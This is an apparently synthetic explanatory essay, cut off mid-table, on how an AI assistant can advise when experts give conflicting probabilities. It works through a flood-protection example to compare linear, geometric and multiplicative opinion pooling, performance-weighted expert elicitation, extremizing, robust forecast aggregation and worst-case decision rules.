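# How an AI assistant should advise when experts disagree: pooling their beliefs or choosing robust options

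## The problem of advising on a decision when experts disagree

People facing a decision often ask experts how likely some event is, and the experts often give different answers. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied what to do then since the mid-twentieth century. Some merge the experts' probabilities into one and pick the option that does best under it. Others keep the probabilities separate and look for an option that does acceptably whichever expert is right. An AI assistant faces the same choice when a user asks for advice and the experts it consults disagree.

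Suppose the owner of a small building near a river asks an AI assistant whether to protect it from floods. The assistant finds that expert A puts the chance of a flood at 10% and expert B puts it at 50%. The owner can do nothing, raise the ground floor, build a wall, or install a costly pump system.

Flood experts disagree, especially about single buildings. According to Fortune's *About 6 million more U.S. homes are at risk of flooding* (2026), one estimate puts about 6 million more American homes at risk than the Federal Emergency Management Agency's official maps show. Dusseau (2026) reviews the few published comparisons of commercial risk models. In one, two flood models of Los Angeles agreed only about one time in four on which properties were at risk. In another, data from two climate-risk firms looked similar for whole states but differed systematically for individual properties, which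 is the level that matters to an owner.

Much of the vocabulary for such problems comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. Here there are two, flood and no flood. An *option* (Savage's word is "act") attaches a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Using the saucer means some extra washing-up in either state, but it saves the other five eggs if the sixth is rotten. Raising the ground floor is a similar precaution in the flood problem. If the owner also doubts whether the wall would hold, Savage's remedy is to split "flood" into two states, one where the wall holds and one where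 it fails.

An expert's *belief* is the set of probabilities they assign to the states. *Utility* measures how good a consequence is for the owner, counting money, trouble and danger. It runs from 0, for an unprotected building under water, to 100, for a dry building on which the owner has spent nothing. A consequence has utility 70, for example, if the owner is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

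The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities in some belief. With a flood probability of p, it is

p × (utility if flood) + (1 − p) × (utility if no flood).

For raising the ground floor under A's belief, that is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. The last two columns below show the results of the same calculation for every option and both experts.

| Option | Utility if flood | Utility if no flood | Expected utility, expert A (10%) | Expected utility, expert B (50%) |
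|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Raise the ground floor | 40 | 90 | 85 | 65 |
| Build a wall | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Install a pump system | 75 | 50 | 52.5 | 62.5 |

A would do nothing and B would build the wall. Both rank raising the ground floor second, five points behind their own favourite. Experts can also disagree and still favour the same option. If B had said 15%, both would have ranked doing nothing first (for B, by 85 to 82.5), and the owner could have ignored the disagreement.

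### Two ways to advise

The assistant can first combine the experts' probabilities into the one the owner should have, and then use it to compare the options. For instance, it could average A's 10% and B's 50% to get 30%, compute each option's expected utility with that figure, and recommend the option with the highest. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) lists several occasions that call for a single figure, including briefing a policymaker, revising one's own opinion, and acting on behalf of a group. This approach gives definite advice, but the result would also be 30% if both experts had said 30%, and an owner might reasonably want to treat those two situations differently.

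The assistant can instead keep the beliefs separate and look for an option that does reasonably well on both. Doing nothing is the best of the four options if A is right and the worst if B is right. The wall is worth 70 on either belief, but that is 20 points less than the best option if A is right. Some decision rules rank options by their lowest expected utility, some rank them by their largest shortfall from the best option, and some only eliminate options that are worse than another option on every belief. With this approach, the assistant doesn't have to decide how much to trust each expert. It does have to decide whose beliefs to include, since one extreme estimate can change the result, and it may end up with several options when the owner wanted one.

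The choice of approach can change how money should be spent. *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) examines public spending on energy research. Three large projects had each collected expert forecasts for five low-carbon technologies and arrived at different probabilities. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the best mix of investments depended significantly on the decision rule.

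### Risk, deep uncertainty and disagreement about values

Economists speak of *risk* when a situation has probabilities that nobody disputes, as with a fair roulette wheel. If A and B had both said 30%, and the owner had no reason to doubt them, the flood would be a case of risk, and the owner could choose the option with the highest expected utility.

*Deep uncertainty* is the harder case. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the RAND research institute, defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of how the driving forces relate, the probabilities, and how to value the outcomes. Baker and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for disagreement or uncertainty about probabilities, and set aside the extreme case where nobody knows anything. The owner has two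 informed figures, so that extreme case does not apply here.

It is useful to leave values out of the definition, because flood experts cannot resolve a disagreement about what matters. Two neighbours might accept the same 10% estimate and still choose differently because one of them stores paintings in the basement. In the example, the utilities are the owner's and stay fixed from here on, so the experts disagree only about the probabilities and the models behind them. Savage compares this to a jury, whose members in legal theory take their values from the law and differ only in their judgements of fact. Baker and colleagues support the same restriction for a practical reason, which is that if beliefs and preferences both vary, so many options may remain that the analysis gives very little guidance.

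In practice the two kinds of disagreement influence each other. Lempert and colleagues expect the parties to a policy dispute to choose whatever probabilities support the position they already hold. For example, a consultant who sells flood walls has a reason to put the chance of a flood at 50% rather than lower.

### Why experts disagree

Before combining A's and B's views, the assistant should find out why they differ. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) sorted the causes of disagreement into ten kinds, based on a literature review and interviews with experts. Some causes come from the expert (competence, motivation), some from the information, and some from the uncertainty of research itself. The paper's examples are from health and nutrition and its interview sample was small, though the researchers expect the list to hold in other fields.

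An assistant should first check whether the experts are answering different questions. For example, A may mean the chance of a flood in one year, while B means the chance over all the years the owner expects to keep the building. If the years are independent, a 10% chance each year comes to 47% over six years and 52% over seven. An estimate of 10% from A and about 50% from B could therefore agree almost perfectly, and averaging them would be a mistake.

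They may also have different evidence. Perhaps A used the river's gauge records and B used an inspection of the drains. The assistant should then try to combine the evidence, and a figure halfway between theirs might not do that. If floods are rare in the district and A and B have each independently found signs of trouble, the right probability could even be above 50%, higher than either expert's figure.

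Experts who share all their evidence can still read it differently. Savage doubted that reasonable people with the same tastes and information would always act alike, though he admitted he had no strong argument for this. Philosophers still debate the *uniqueness thesis*, which Elkin and Pettigrew state as the claim that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a given proposition. If the thesis is true, at least one of A and B has misjudged the evidence, and averaging their figures hedges against not knowing which. But both may be reasonable if the thesis is false, and then it is less clear what the average is supposed to estimate.

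In a much-discussed case from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and arrive at $43 and $45 a share. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers equal credence, rather than settle on $44, which neither of them believes. Thomas Kelly objects that no single response fits every such case, because how far to move depends on the original evidence as well as on the evidence of possible errors that the disagreement provides. An assistant should therefore examine the experts' reasoning when it can, and otherwise trust them equally.

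Disagreement between models is harder to resolve. One of the Los Angeles flood models represents storm drains and fine-scale drainage in detail, and the choice of what to represent affects the results whatever rainfall figure is entered. Lempert and colleagues argue that no test can settle how a model of the long-term future should be structured, because nobody can repeatedly compare its predictions with outcomes. The case for keeping beliefs separate is strongest for such models, since any weights on them would be close to guesswork. But forecasts of next year's floods can be checked at thousands of addresses, and a model that does badly can be given less weight.

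Finally, one expert may be better than the other. If B has a long record of false alarms, B's 50% deserves less weight, or none. Users are poorly placed to judge this alone. Research cited by Deroover and colleagues suggests that laypeople cannot tell whether experts disagree because of incompetence or different research processes, or whether they disagree because of conflicting interests or different outlooks. Explaining the disagreement does not always resolve it, either. One expert they interviewed pointed out that a bad motive gives readers grounds to dismiss a claim, but being told that the problem is complex gives them no reason to dismiss either claim.

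### Where the two approaches come from

The practice of settling the belief first rests on Savage's book, which lays down postulates about choice and proves that anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility on a single set of probabilities. A central postulate is the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two options have the same consequence in some state, that consequence should not affect the choice between them. The theory is about one person and does not cover how that person should use the beliefs of two experts, so someone who accepts it needs a way to combine those beliefs into one. Elkin and Pettigrew report that researchers have studied the candidate rules systematically since at least the 1960s, by listing properties that a good rule should have and working out which of them (very rarely all) can hold together.

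The other tradition is as old. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty", and in the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald judged statistical procedures by their worst possible results, without assigning probabilities to the states. Savage contributed to this tradition too. One chapter of his book considers a group whose members share utilities but differ in their probabilities, and suggests a minimax rule similar to Wald's, under which the group minimizes the largest loss that any member foresees. Savage later became less favorable to such rules. The preface to the second edition lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school of statistics, though the book still includes the chapter.

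*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) poses the best-known challenge to Savage's postulates. It describes two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. Most people would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from Urn I fits both preferences. The preference about red implies that red has less than an even chance in Urn I, and the preference about black implies the same of black, but the two chances must sum to one. Ellsberg concluded that such people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, though they do not actually expect it.

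The flood owner can face the same contrast. A 30% chance that rests on a century of records resembles Urn II, and a 30% that averages A and B is closer to Urn I. The urn choices don't establish whether the owner *should* treat them differently. Ellsberg relied on responses gathered under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", although a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman strongly supported part of the pattern. He was also more interested in predicting considered choices than in laying down norms. He mentions another possible inference, favoured by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that people need more drill in the postulates.

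Planners reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Lempert and colleagues accept that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for choosing where its assumptions hold. They object to what they call "predict-then-act", which means making a forecast and then optimising for it. They argue that over several decades nobody can know the likelihood of the events that will matter most, and that a plan optimised for the best guess may fail when something unexpected happens. They would look for strategies that perform reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. The argument is strongest for problems like climate policy, which span a century and involve many parties who disagree. It is weaker for a single owner with one building near a river that people have measured for generations, though climate change makes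 the old measurements a less reliable guide than they were.

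## Pooling the experts' probabilities into one belief

One argument for pooling is that it keeps the owner's decisions consistent. An owner who relied on B's 50% for one decision and A's 10% for another might pay 45 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the building floods, then sell an identical contract to a neighbour for 15 cents. Together these trades lose 30 cents whether or not the building floods. An owner who used 30% throughout would refuse both. But an owner who kept the two beliefs separate and refused any trade that either expert thought bad would also refuse both, so this argument does not rule out keeping them separate. Savage's theorem gives a stronger reason to use one belief, but only for an owner who wants to obey all of its postulates. That owner has to choose as if each event had a single probability.

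A single belief is also easy to reuse. Once the owner has the figure of 30%, they can use it to help decide how much insurance to buy or whether to move the boiler upstairs, and they can revise it when a new survey comes in. If they had only a recommendation to raise the ground floor, they could not use it to make these later decisions.

Finally, a single probability can be scored against what happens. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a flood and 0 for none, so lower scores are better. If the flood comes, A scores 0.81 and B 0.25, an average of 0.53, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it does not come, A scores 0.01 and B 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the 30% forecast scores 0.09. Either way, the averaged forecast does 0.04 better than the experts do on average, though it can do worse than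 the better expert, as it does against A when there is no flood. An assistant that advises thousands of owners can also check whether about 30% of the buildings it rated at 30% flooded. An answer of "between 10% and 50%" is much harder to show to be wrong.

These are reasons to have one probability, but they don't determine which one. The three best-known pooling rules produce very different probabilities for the owner's building.

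### The linear pool

A *linear pool* is a weighted average. For each state s,

pooled probability of s = w₁ × P₁(s) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(s),

where Pᵢ(s) is expert i's probability and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With equal weights the flood gets 30%. The expected utilities are then 70 for doing nothing, 75 for raising the ground floor, 70 for the wall and 57.5 for the pump system, so the assistant would recommend raising the floor. It would recommend the same for any figure between 20% and 40%. Below that range doing nothing is best, and above it the wall is best until 80%, where the pump system takes over.

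The 75 is also the average of the 85 that A would compute for the raised floor and the 65 that B would. The same holds for every option, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. So if every expert's beliefs give one option a higher expected utility than another, the linear pool does too.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review the axioms behind each rule. When there are more than two states, only the linear pool satisfies both *eventwise independence* and *unanimity preservation*. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to adopt any belief that all the experts share. The first axiom protects against agenda manipulation, since nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. Its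 drawback is that each expert's weight must be the same for every event, or the pooled probabilities may not add up. If A knows rivers and B knows drains, a linear pool cannot give each more weight on their own subject.

### The geometric pool

A *geometric pool* multiplies the experts' probabilities for each state, after raising each to the power of that expert's weight, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

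pooled probability of s = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ.

With only two states, odds (the probability of a flood divided by the probability of no flood) are simpler to work with. A's odds are 1/9 and B's are 1. Their geometric average is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. Raising the floor is still the best option, with an expected utility of 77.5.

Extreme forecasts have more influence in the geometric pool than in the linear one. If A had said 1% instead of 10%, the linear pool would have dropped to 25.5% and the geometric pool to 9%. An expert who says zero would force the geometric pool to zero regardless of what the others say, and Dietrich and List define the rule only for experts who give every state a probability above zero.

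The main argument for the geometric pool concerns new information. Suppose the weather service issues a warning that is three times as likely when a flood is coming as when it is not. The warning raises A's probability to 25% and B's to 75%, and the geometric pool of those is 50%. If the assistant pools first, it gets 25%, and the warning raises that to 50% as well. The linear pool gives 50% if the experts update first and 56% if the assistant pools first. With a weaker warning, 1.6 times as likely before a flood, the linear pool gives 38% if the experts update first and 41% if the assistant pools first, enough to change the recommendation from the raised floor to the wall. *External Bayesianity* is the axiom that requires both orders to give the same result. Dietrich and List point out that when a pool violates it, someone who controls when information is released can influence the result.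 Geometric pools satisfy both this axiom and unanimity preservation, though other rules do as well.

### The multiplicative pool

The geometric pool always lies between the experts' probabilities when there are two states. That makes sense if A and B have seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently. If they have seen different evidence, the right probability may lie outside that range.

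A *multiplicative pool* multiplies the experts' probabilities without taking a root, and corrects for what they had in common at the start. For two experts and one event,

pooled odds = A's odds × B's odds ÷ prior odds.

The prior is the probability that both experts would have given before looking at their own evidence. Suppose 5% of the buildings in the district flood over the period in question, and both experts started from that rate. The prior odds are then 1/19, so the pooled odds are (1/9 × 1) ÷ (1/19) = 19/9, a probability of 68%. The wall is now the best option at 70, followed by the pump system at 67, the raised floor at 56 and doing nothing at 32.

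Combining 10% and 50% gives 68% because both experts found signs of trouble. Even 10% is high for this district. If A's gauge records moved the odds from 1/19 to 1/9, they roughly doubled them. B's inspection of the drains moved the odds from 1/19 to 1, a factor of 19. Someone who had seen both the records and the drains would apply both factors and arrive at a probability above B's 50%, which leaves out A's evidence.

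The calculation assumes that each expert's probability is a sound reading of the evidence, that the experts share the same prior, and that their evidence is independent given whether the flood will come. If A and B both reacted to the same wet winter, multiplying counts the winter twice. An assistant would make the same mistake if it treated several web pages copied from one report as independent evidence.

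Even when the experts' evidence is independent, multiplying their odds counts the prior twice. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give an example with a prior of 80% and two experts who both say 89%. Multiplying the experts' odds gives a probability of 98.5%, and then dividing by the prior odds gives the correct 94.1%.

For the owner, the choice of prior matters more than anything else in the calculation:

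| Pool | Flood probability | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 30% | Raise the ground floor |
| Geometric, equal weights | 25% | Raise the ground floor |
| Multiplicative, prior 5% | 68% | Build a wall |
| Multiplicative, prior 20% | 31% | Raise the ground floor |
| Multiplicative, prior 50% | 10% | Do nothing |

If the experts started from a prior of 50%, B's answer of 50% adds no evidence, and the pooled probability is A's 10%. So before multiplying anything, an assistant has to find the base rate the experts started from.

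Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only ones that satisfy *individualwise Bayesianity*. This axiom requires the pooled belief to be the same whether one expert learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They also explain why unanimity preservation fails here. If several climate experts each reach 90% from a much lower prior, on separate evidence, the group's probability should be higher than 90%.

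### Which rule fits which situation

The linear pool sometimes gives exactly the right probability, so Dietrich and List overgeneralize when they conclude that it can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), a question mentions "Cambridge", which may be the English or the American city. One source gives the probability that the claim is true of the English city, and another gives it for the American one. If the two readings are equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is the plain average. In the owner's case, A might have arrived at 10% by assuming that the council will clear the drains, and B at 50% by assuming that it won't. If the council is as likely to clear them as not, the chance of a flood is 30%.

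Tammet and colleagues worked out such a situation for each common rule, checked it by simulation, and measured how much is lost by using the wrong rule. They imagined someone who bets on each question at even odds and splits the money between yes and no according to the pooled probability. The money grows fastest if that probability is correct. The table gives the growth lost per question, in bits. Each bit lost halves the bettor's wealth compared with someone who knows the true probability.

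| How the two reports arose | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each describes one of two equally likely cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, sound reports | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, both experts overconfident | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the last row, each expert states log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) twice as large as the evidence justifies, and the geometric pool happens to correct this exactly. The small losses compound, so a bettor who averages when the evidence is independent has about 1/478 of the ideal bettor's wealth after 100 questions. In a variant with a prior of 30%, failing to divide out the prior added 0.056 bits of loss per question.

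The geometric pool's largest loss in the table is 0.070, smaller than the largest loss of either rival, so it is a reasonable default for an assistant that cannot find out how the reports arose. But the three situations are artificial, and a different selection could favour another rule. Tammet and colleagues used two sources and assumed that the process behind the reports was known, without studying how to infer it from data.

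A bad choice of pooling rule is easy to miss. The linear, geometric and multiplicative pools (the last with a prior of 50%) all give more than 50% in exactly the same cases, when the two reports sum to more than 100%. A test that counts only how often the pooled forecast was on the right side of 50% therefore cannot distinguish them. But the pools can fall on different sides of 20%, 40% and 80%, where the owner's decision changes.

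Once the assistant knows why A and B differ, it can choose a rule. If they read the same flood map differently, that suggests the geometric pool. If one has gauge records and the other has inspected the drains, that suggests multiplication with the district's base rate. If they make different assumptions about the council, that suggests an average. Real cases often combine these reasons. In one of the simulations, the experts shared one observation and each had another of their own. No single adjustment of the log-odds could remove the error, because the right correction depended on what the shared observation was.

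### When a decision depends on two events

Pooling can also go wrong when the outcome depends on more than one event. Suppose one expert gives event X a 90% chance and event Y 10%, another gives X 10% and Y 90%, and both consider the events independent. Each puts the chance that both happen at 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Both experts would turn down a bet that costs 0.15 and pays 1 if X and Y both happen, since each would expect to lose 0.06.

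An assistant that averages the inputs gets 50% for X and 50% for Y. The experts agree that the events are independent, so the assistant multiplies the two averages and gets 25% for both happening. At that probability the bet has an expected gain of 0.10, so the assistant recommends it even though both experts reject it.

The alternative is to pool the *joint distribution*, the probabilities of all four combinations:

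| | Both happen | Only X | Only Y | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| Second expert | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% |
| Linear pool | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Geometric pool | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The linear pool keeps the 9%, so an assistant using it would reject the bet. Linear pooling always preserves a preference that all the experts share. But it makes X and Y dependent, even though the experts agreed they were independent. The pooled probability of Y is 18% if X happens and 82% if it does not. In this example, the geometric pool and the multiplicative pool with a uniform prior both give each combination a probability of 25%. Both keep X and Y independent, and an assistant using either would accept the bet.

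The loss of independence can be reasonable. If one of the experts is right and the owner doesn't know which, seeing X happen is a reason to put more trust in the first expert, who thinks Y unlikely. Dietrich and List also doubt that a pool should preserve every independence, since two events can be uncorrelated by accident. They would preserve only independence that comes from how the causes are connected. Wagner proved in 1984 that no rule satisfying eventwise independence preserves independence between events in general, apart from degenerate rules such as always following one expert.

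Accepting the bet can also be right. Suppose the first expert has independent evidence for X and against Y, the second has equally strong evidence against X and for Y, and all four combinations were equally likely beforehand. The evidence then cancels out and 25% is correct, although each expert would refuse the bet based on their own evidence alone. As in the flood example, the right choice depends on whether the experts have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently.

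An assistant should at least avoid getting 25% by accident. When damage requires both a high river and blocked drains, it should ask each expert for the probability that both happen. If it averages the experts' probabilities for each event separately, it may rely on an assumption about evidence that it never examined.

### Weighting experts by their record

So far A and B have had equal weight. The best-tested alternative is the *Classical Model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. The analyst first asks the experts *seed questions*, which come from their own field and have answers the analyst already knows. An assistant might ask A and B for last winter's highest water level at twenty points along the river. The experts answer with ranges rather than single numbers, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains how these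 are scored for calibration and informativeness. Experts are well calibrated if the truth falls inside their 25% ranges a quarter of the time, and informative if their ranges are narrow. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, though *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that experts who fall below a chosen threshold get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' distributions in a linear pool.

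Experts' accuracy is worth checking. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 cases in an early comparison. They also did so in 32 of the 33 later studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. But both comparisons tested the weights on the same seed questions that had produced them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the early comparison also judged the winner by the performance-weighting method's own formula, which may have favoured that method.

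A fairer test is to set some seed questions aside, compute the weights from the rest, and score the pool on those set aside. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014 for the large database of past studies. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* shows the results for 62 studies and concludes that performance weights are worthwhile.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared ways of producing a single best guess, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The baseline was the average of the experts' medians. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved on the baseline by 46%. Doing the same with performance weights improved on it by 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling distributions instead of point guesses.

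Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, suggests a reason. The errors in experts' point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, which means that huge misses are fairly common, and averages of these forecasts may never stabilize, however many experts contribute. A probability cannot be off by more than 100 percentage points, so this problem doesn't affect the owner's flood figure, but it could affect the result if the assistant averaged guesses about the repair bill.

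Cooke co-authored much of this evidence, and others are more doubtful. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Bolger and Rowe, who object that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) partly supports both sides. It simulates panels of eight experts who answer 20 seed questions, then tests the pools on 40 new ones. Performance weights without a threshold cut the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual optimised version, which puts almost all the weight on one or two experts, gained little or nothing. Results are also mixed outside Cooke's format. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which studied forecasts of US disease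 cases and deaths, found that performance weights could improve a pool of computer models for deaths. With missing forecasts treated the same way, the weights did not improve a pool of human and computer forecasts, and they made a pool of human forecasts worse.

A short test can probably identify a clearly bad expert, but it can't justify weighting experts A and B 60/40 rather than 50/50. Near-equal weights are safer when the two score about the same.

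### Extremizing, and adding a model's forecast

Forecasters with separate evidence tend to produce averages that are too close to the middle. Tammet and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that the average of different, individually calibrated forecasts is in general not calibrated itself. One remedy is *extremizing*, which takes the experts' average log-odds and multiplies it by a factor γ greater than one:

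pooled log-odds = γ × average of the experts' log-odds.

A factor of 1 gives the geometric pool. With two experts, a factor of 2 gives the multiplicative pool with a prior of 50%. In 2014, Baron and colleagues and Satopää and colleagues each found that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments, where many people forecast the same events.

The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, it was 2 when two sound forecasters had independent evidence, and 1 when they had the same evidence. It was 4 when their evidence was independent and both were underconfident, with log-odds half as large as they should have been. When they shared half their evidence, the best factor was 1.2, and some error remained. Tournament organizers can estimate the factor from thousands of resolved questions, but an assistant with two flood experts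 doesn't have enough data to do so.

Extremizing pushes a forecast away from 50%, which assumes that someone with no information would say 50%. For rare events, that assumption is wrong. In the owner's case, a factor of 1.5 lowers the geometric pool's 25% to 16%, and the advice changes to doing nothing. But if the base rate is 5%, both experts' figures are above that and so are evidence for a flood, and the multiplicative pool gives 68%. A factor fitted to tournament questions could therefore make advice about rare disasters worse.

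The assistant may also have its own forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied when such a forecast improves on an existing one. They collected 4,974 yes/no questions with known outcomes, along with forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. Four open-weight language models then answered the questions without web search or access to the existing forecasts. The researchers estimated the pooling weights only from questions that had resolved earlier.

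The best language model on its own had a Brier score 24.94% worse than the existing forecasts after recalibration, but adding the models to the pool improved those forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). A weaker forecaster can help if its mistakes differ from those of the existing forecasts. If g is the existing forecast and f is the model's, the simplest pool is g + λ(f − g), and the best λ is positive when outcomes tend to fall on the model's side of g. The corrections were larger in thin markets and small crowds than in busy ones.

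When the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own, their measured contribution fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 in Brier score. An assistant that means to count its own estimate as a separate one should therefore form it before reading A's and B's. The models were fairly old, worked without retrieval, and made their forecasts after the fact, with controls for what they could have known, so the size of the gain may well differ for current assistants. The finding that a less accurate source can deserve some weight rests on simple algebra and should carry over.

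### Choosing the pooling rule by its worst case

Often the assistant has no track record for the experts, doesn't know their prior, and can't find out how their evidence is related. Robust forecast aggregation is the search for a pooling rule that does tolerably well whatever the prior is and however the evidence is related. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky began this line of work in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017), after finding three weather services that gave 60%, 77% and 90% for rain in Tel Aviv on the same day.

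They compare a rule with an imaginary forecaster who knows the prior and how the evidence arises, and who sees all the evidence. The rule's *regret* is the expected amount by which its squared error exceeds this forecaster's, in the worst case that the assumptions allow. The best rule has the smallest regret. This regret measures forecast accuracy, unlike the regret of an option, which is measured in the owner's utilities.

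By this standard, the plain average does poorly. Suppose the prior is 50%, one expert has learned nothing and the other knows the truth. The first says 50% and the second says either 0% or 100%, so the average is 25% or 75%. It is off by a quarter either way, which gives a regret of 1/16, or 0.0625. Always following the more extreme expert is no better, with a regret of at least 0.0714.

Arieli and colleagues found much better rules for two cases. In the first, one expert has all of the other's evidence and more, but nobody knows which expert it is. Their rule weights each forecast x by its *precision*, 1/(x(1 − x)), with a gentler weighting when the forecasts are more than 40 percentage points apart. Its regret is about 0.0225, and they prove that no rule can do better. In the second case, the experts have independent evidence and an unknown shared prior. Here they use the average of the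 two forecasts as a guess for the prior, then apply the multiplicative pool. This rule's regret is 0.0260, and no rule can achieve less than 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation (2024)* later showed how to compute nearly optimal rules for this second case.

For the owner, both rules give 21%. The two formulas are algebraically the same when forecasts are no more than 40 points apart. The 21% is just above the 20% above which raising the floor is better than doing nothing, so the two options are nearly tied.

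These results assume that the experts' combined evidence could in principle settle whether the flood will come. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the evidence is about a hidden condition, such as whether the building is at high or low risk, and that chance then determines whether it floods. This is closer to real flood forecasting. They propose adding the experts' log-odds and multiplying the sum by 0.585. A multiplier of 0.5 would give the geometric pool and 1 would give plain multiplication, so their rule is a geometric pool with mild extremizing. For independent evidence, its worst-case regret is 0.0255, compared with 0.0311 for the rule that estimates the prior from the average and 0.0625 for the plain average. No rule can get below 0.0234. In the owner's case, Chen and colleagues' rule gives a flood probability of 22%.

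The guarantees depend on limits to how the experts' evidence can be related. In an example from Arieli and colleagues without such limits, two experts each see one of two signals, and the event happens exactly when the signals differ. Neither signal is useful on its own, so both experts say 50%, although together they could have known the answer. If such cases are possible, no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4, and always answering 50% guarantees 1/4. Even if all the experts have independent evidence of the same quality, the lowest regret a rule can guarantee rises toward 1/4 as their number grows, because the imaginary forecaster learns more from each new expert while the pooling rule still lacks the prior.

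A worst-case rule also leaves out information the owner may have. The 21% and 22% figures protect against any prior, including 50%. If the district's records put the base rate at 5%, and the evidence is independent, the right figure is still 68%, and the robust rules' estimates are far too low. Arieli and colleagues note that when the evidence is independent, the ideal calculation needs only the forecasts and the prior. An assistant would usually help the owner more by looking up the base rate than by refining a rule that works without one.

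An assistant can also ask each expert to predict what the others will recommend. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) study this in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, with two experts who each recommend one of two actions. If the experts' evidence is independent but may differ in quality, following the one who better predicts the other lowers the worst-case regret from 0.5 to 1/3, among rules that don't randomise. Without the independence assumption, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always following the first expert, even if it uses the predictions.

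De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, apply the worst case to the decision itself. They assume that the adviser knows how reliable each source is on its own but not how the sources are correlated. In their example, a health agency must decide whom to treat for Covid when half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Going by cough alone guarantees an average of 8.5 per patient, and going by fever alone guarantees 6.5. No way of using both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5. With two states and two actions, using the best source and ignoring the rest always gives the highest guarantee.

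With more actions, several sources can be useful. De Oliveira and colleagues put the actions in order, compare each with the next, and use the best source for each comparison. The owner's assistant might rely on A to decide between doing nothing and raising the floor, and on B to decide between raising the floor and building the wall. To do this, the assistant needs to know how good A and B are at each comparison, and to see the evidence they used as well as their final probabilities. The method gives the owner a decision without producing a single pooled probability.

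## Choosing by the worst case or the largest regret

An assistant can recommend one option without merging A's and B's beliefs. Several decision rules score each option across the whole *set of beliefs*, here every flood probability from A's 10% to B's 50%. An owner who follows such a rule may break Savage's postulates, so anyone who recommends such a rule has to explain why breaking them can be rational.

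### Known and unknown odds

The choices between Ellsberg's two urns conflict with Savage's postulates taken together. Ellsberg also gave an example in which people's choices conflict with the sure-thing principle alone. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. People choose between the first two bets below, and then between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
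|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
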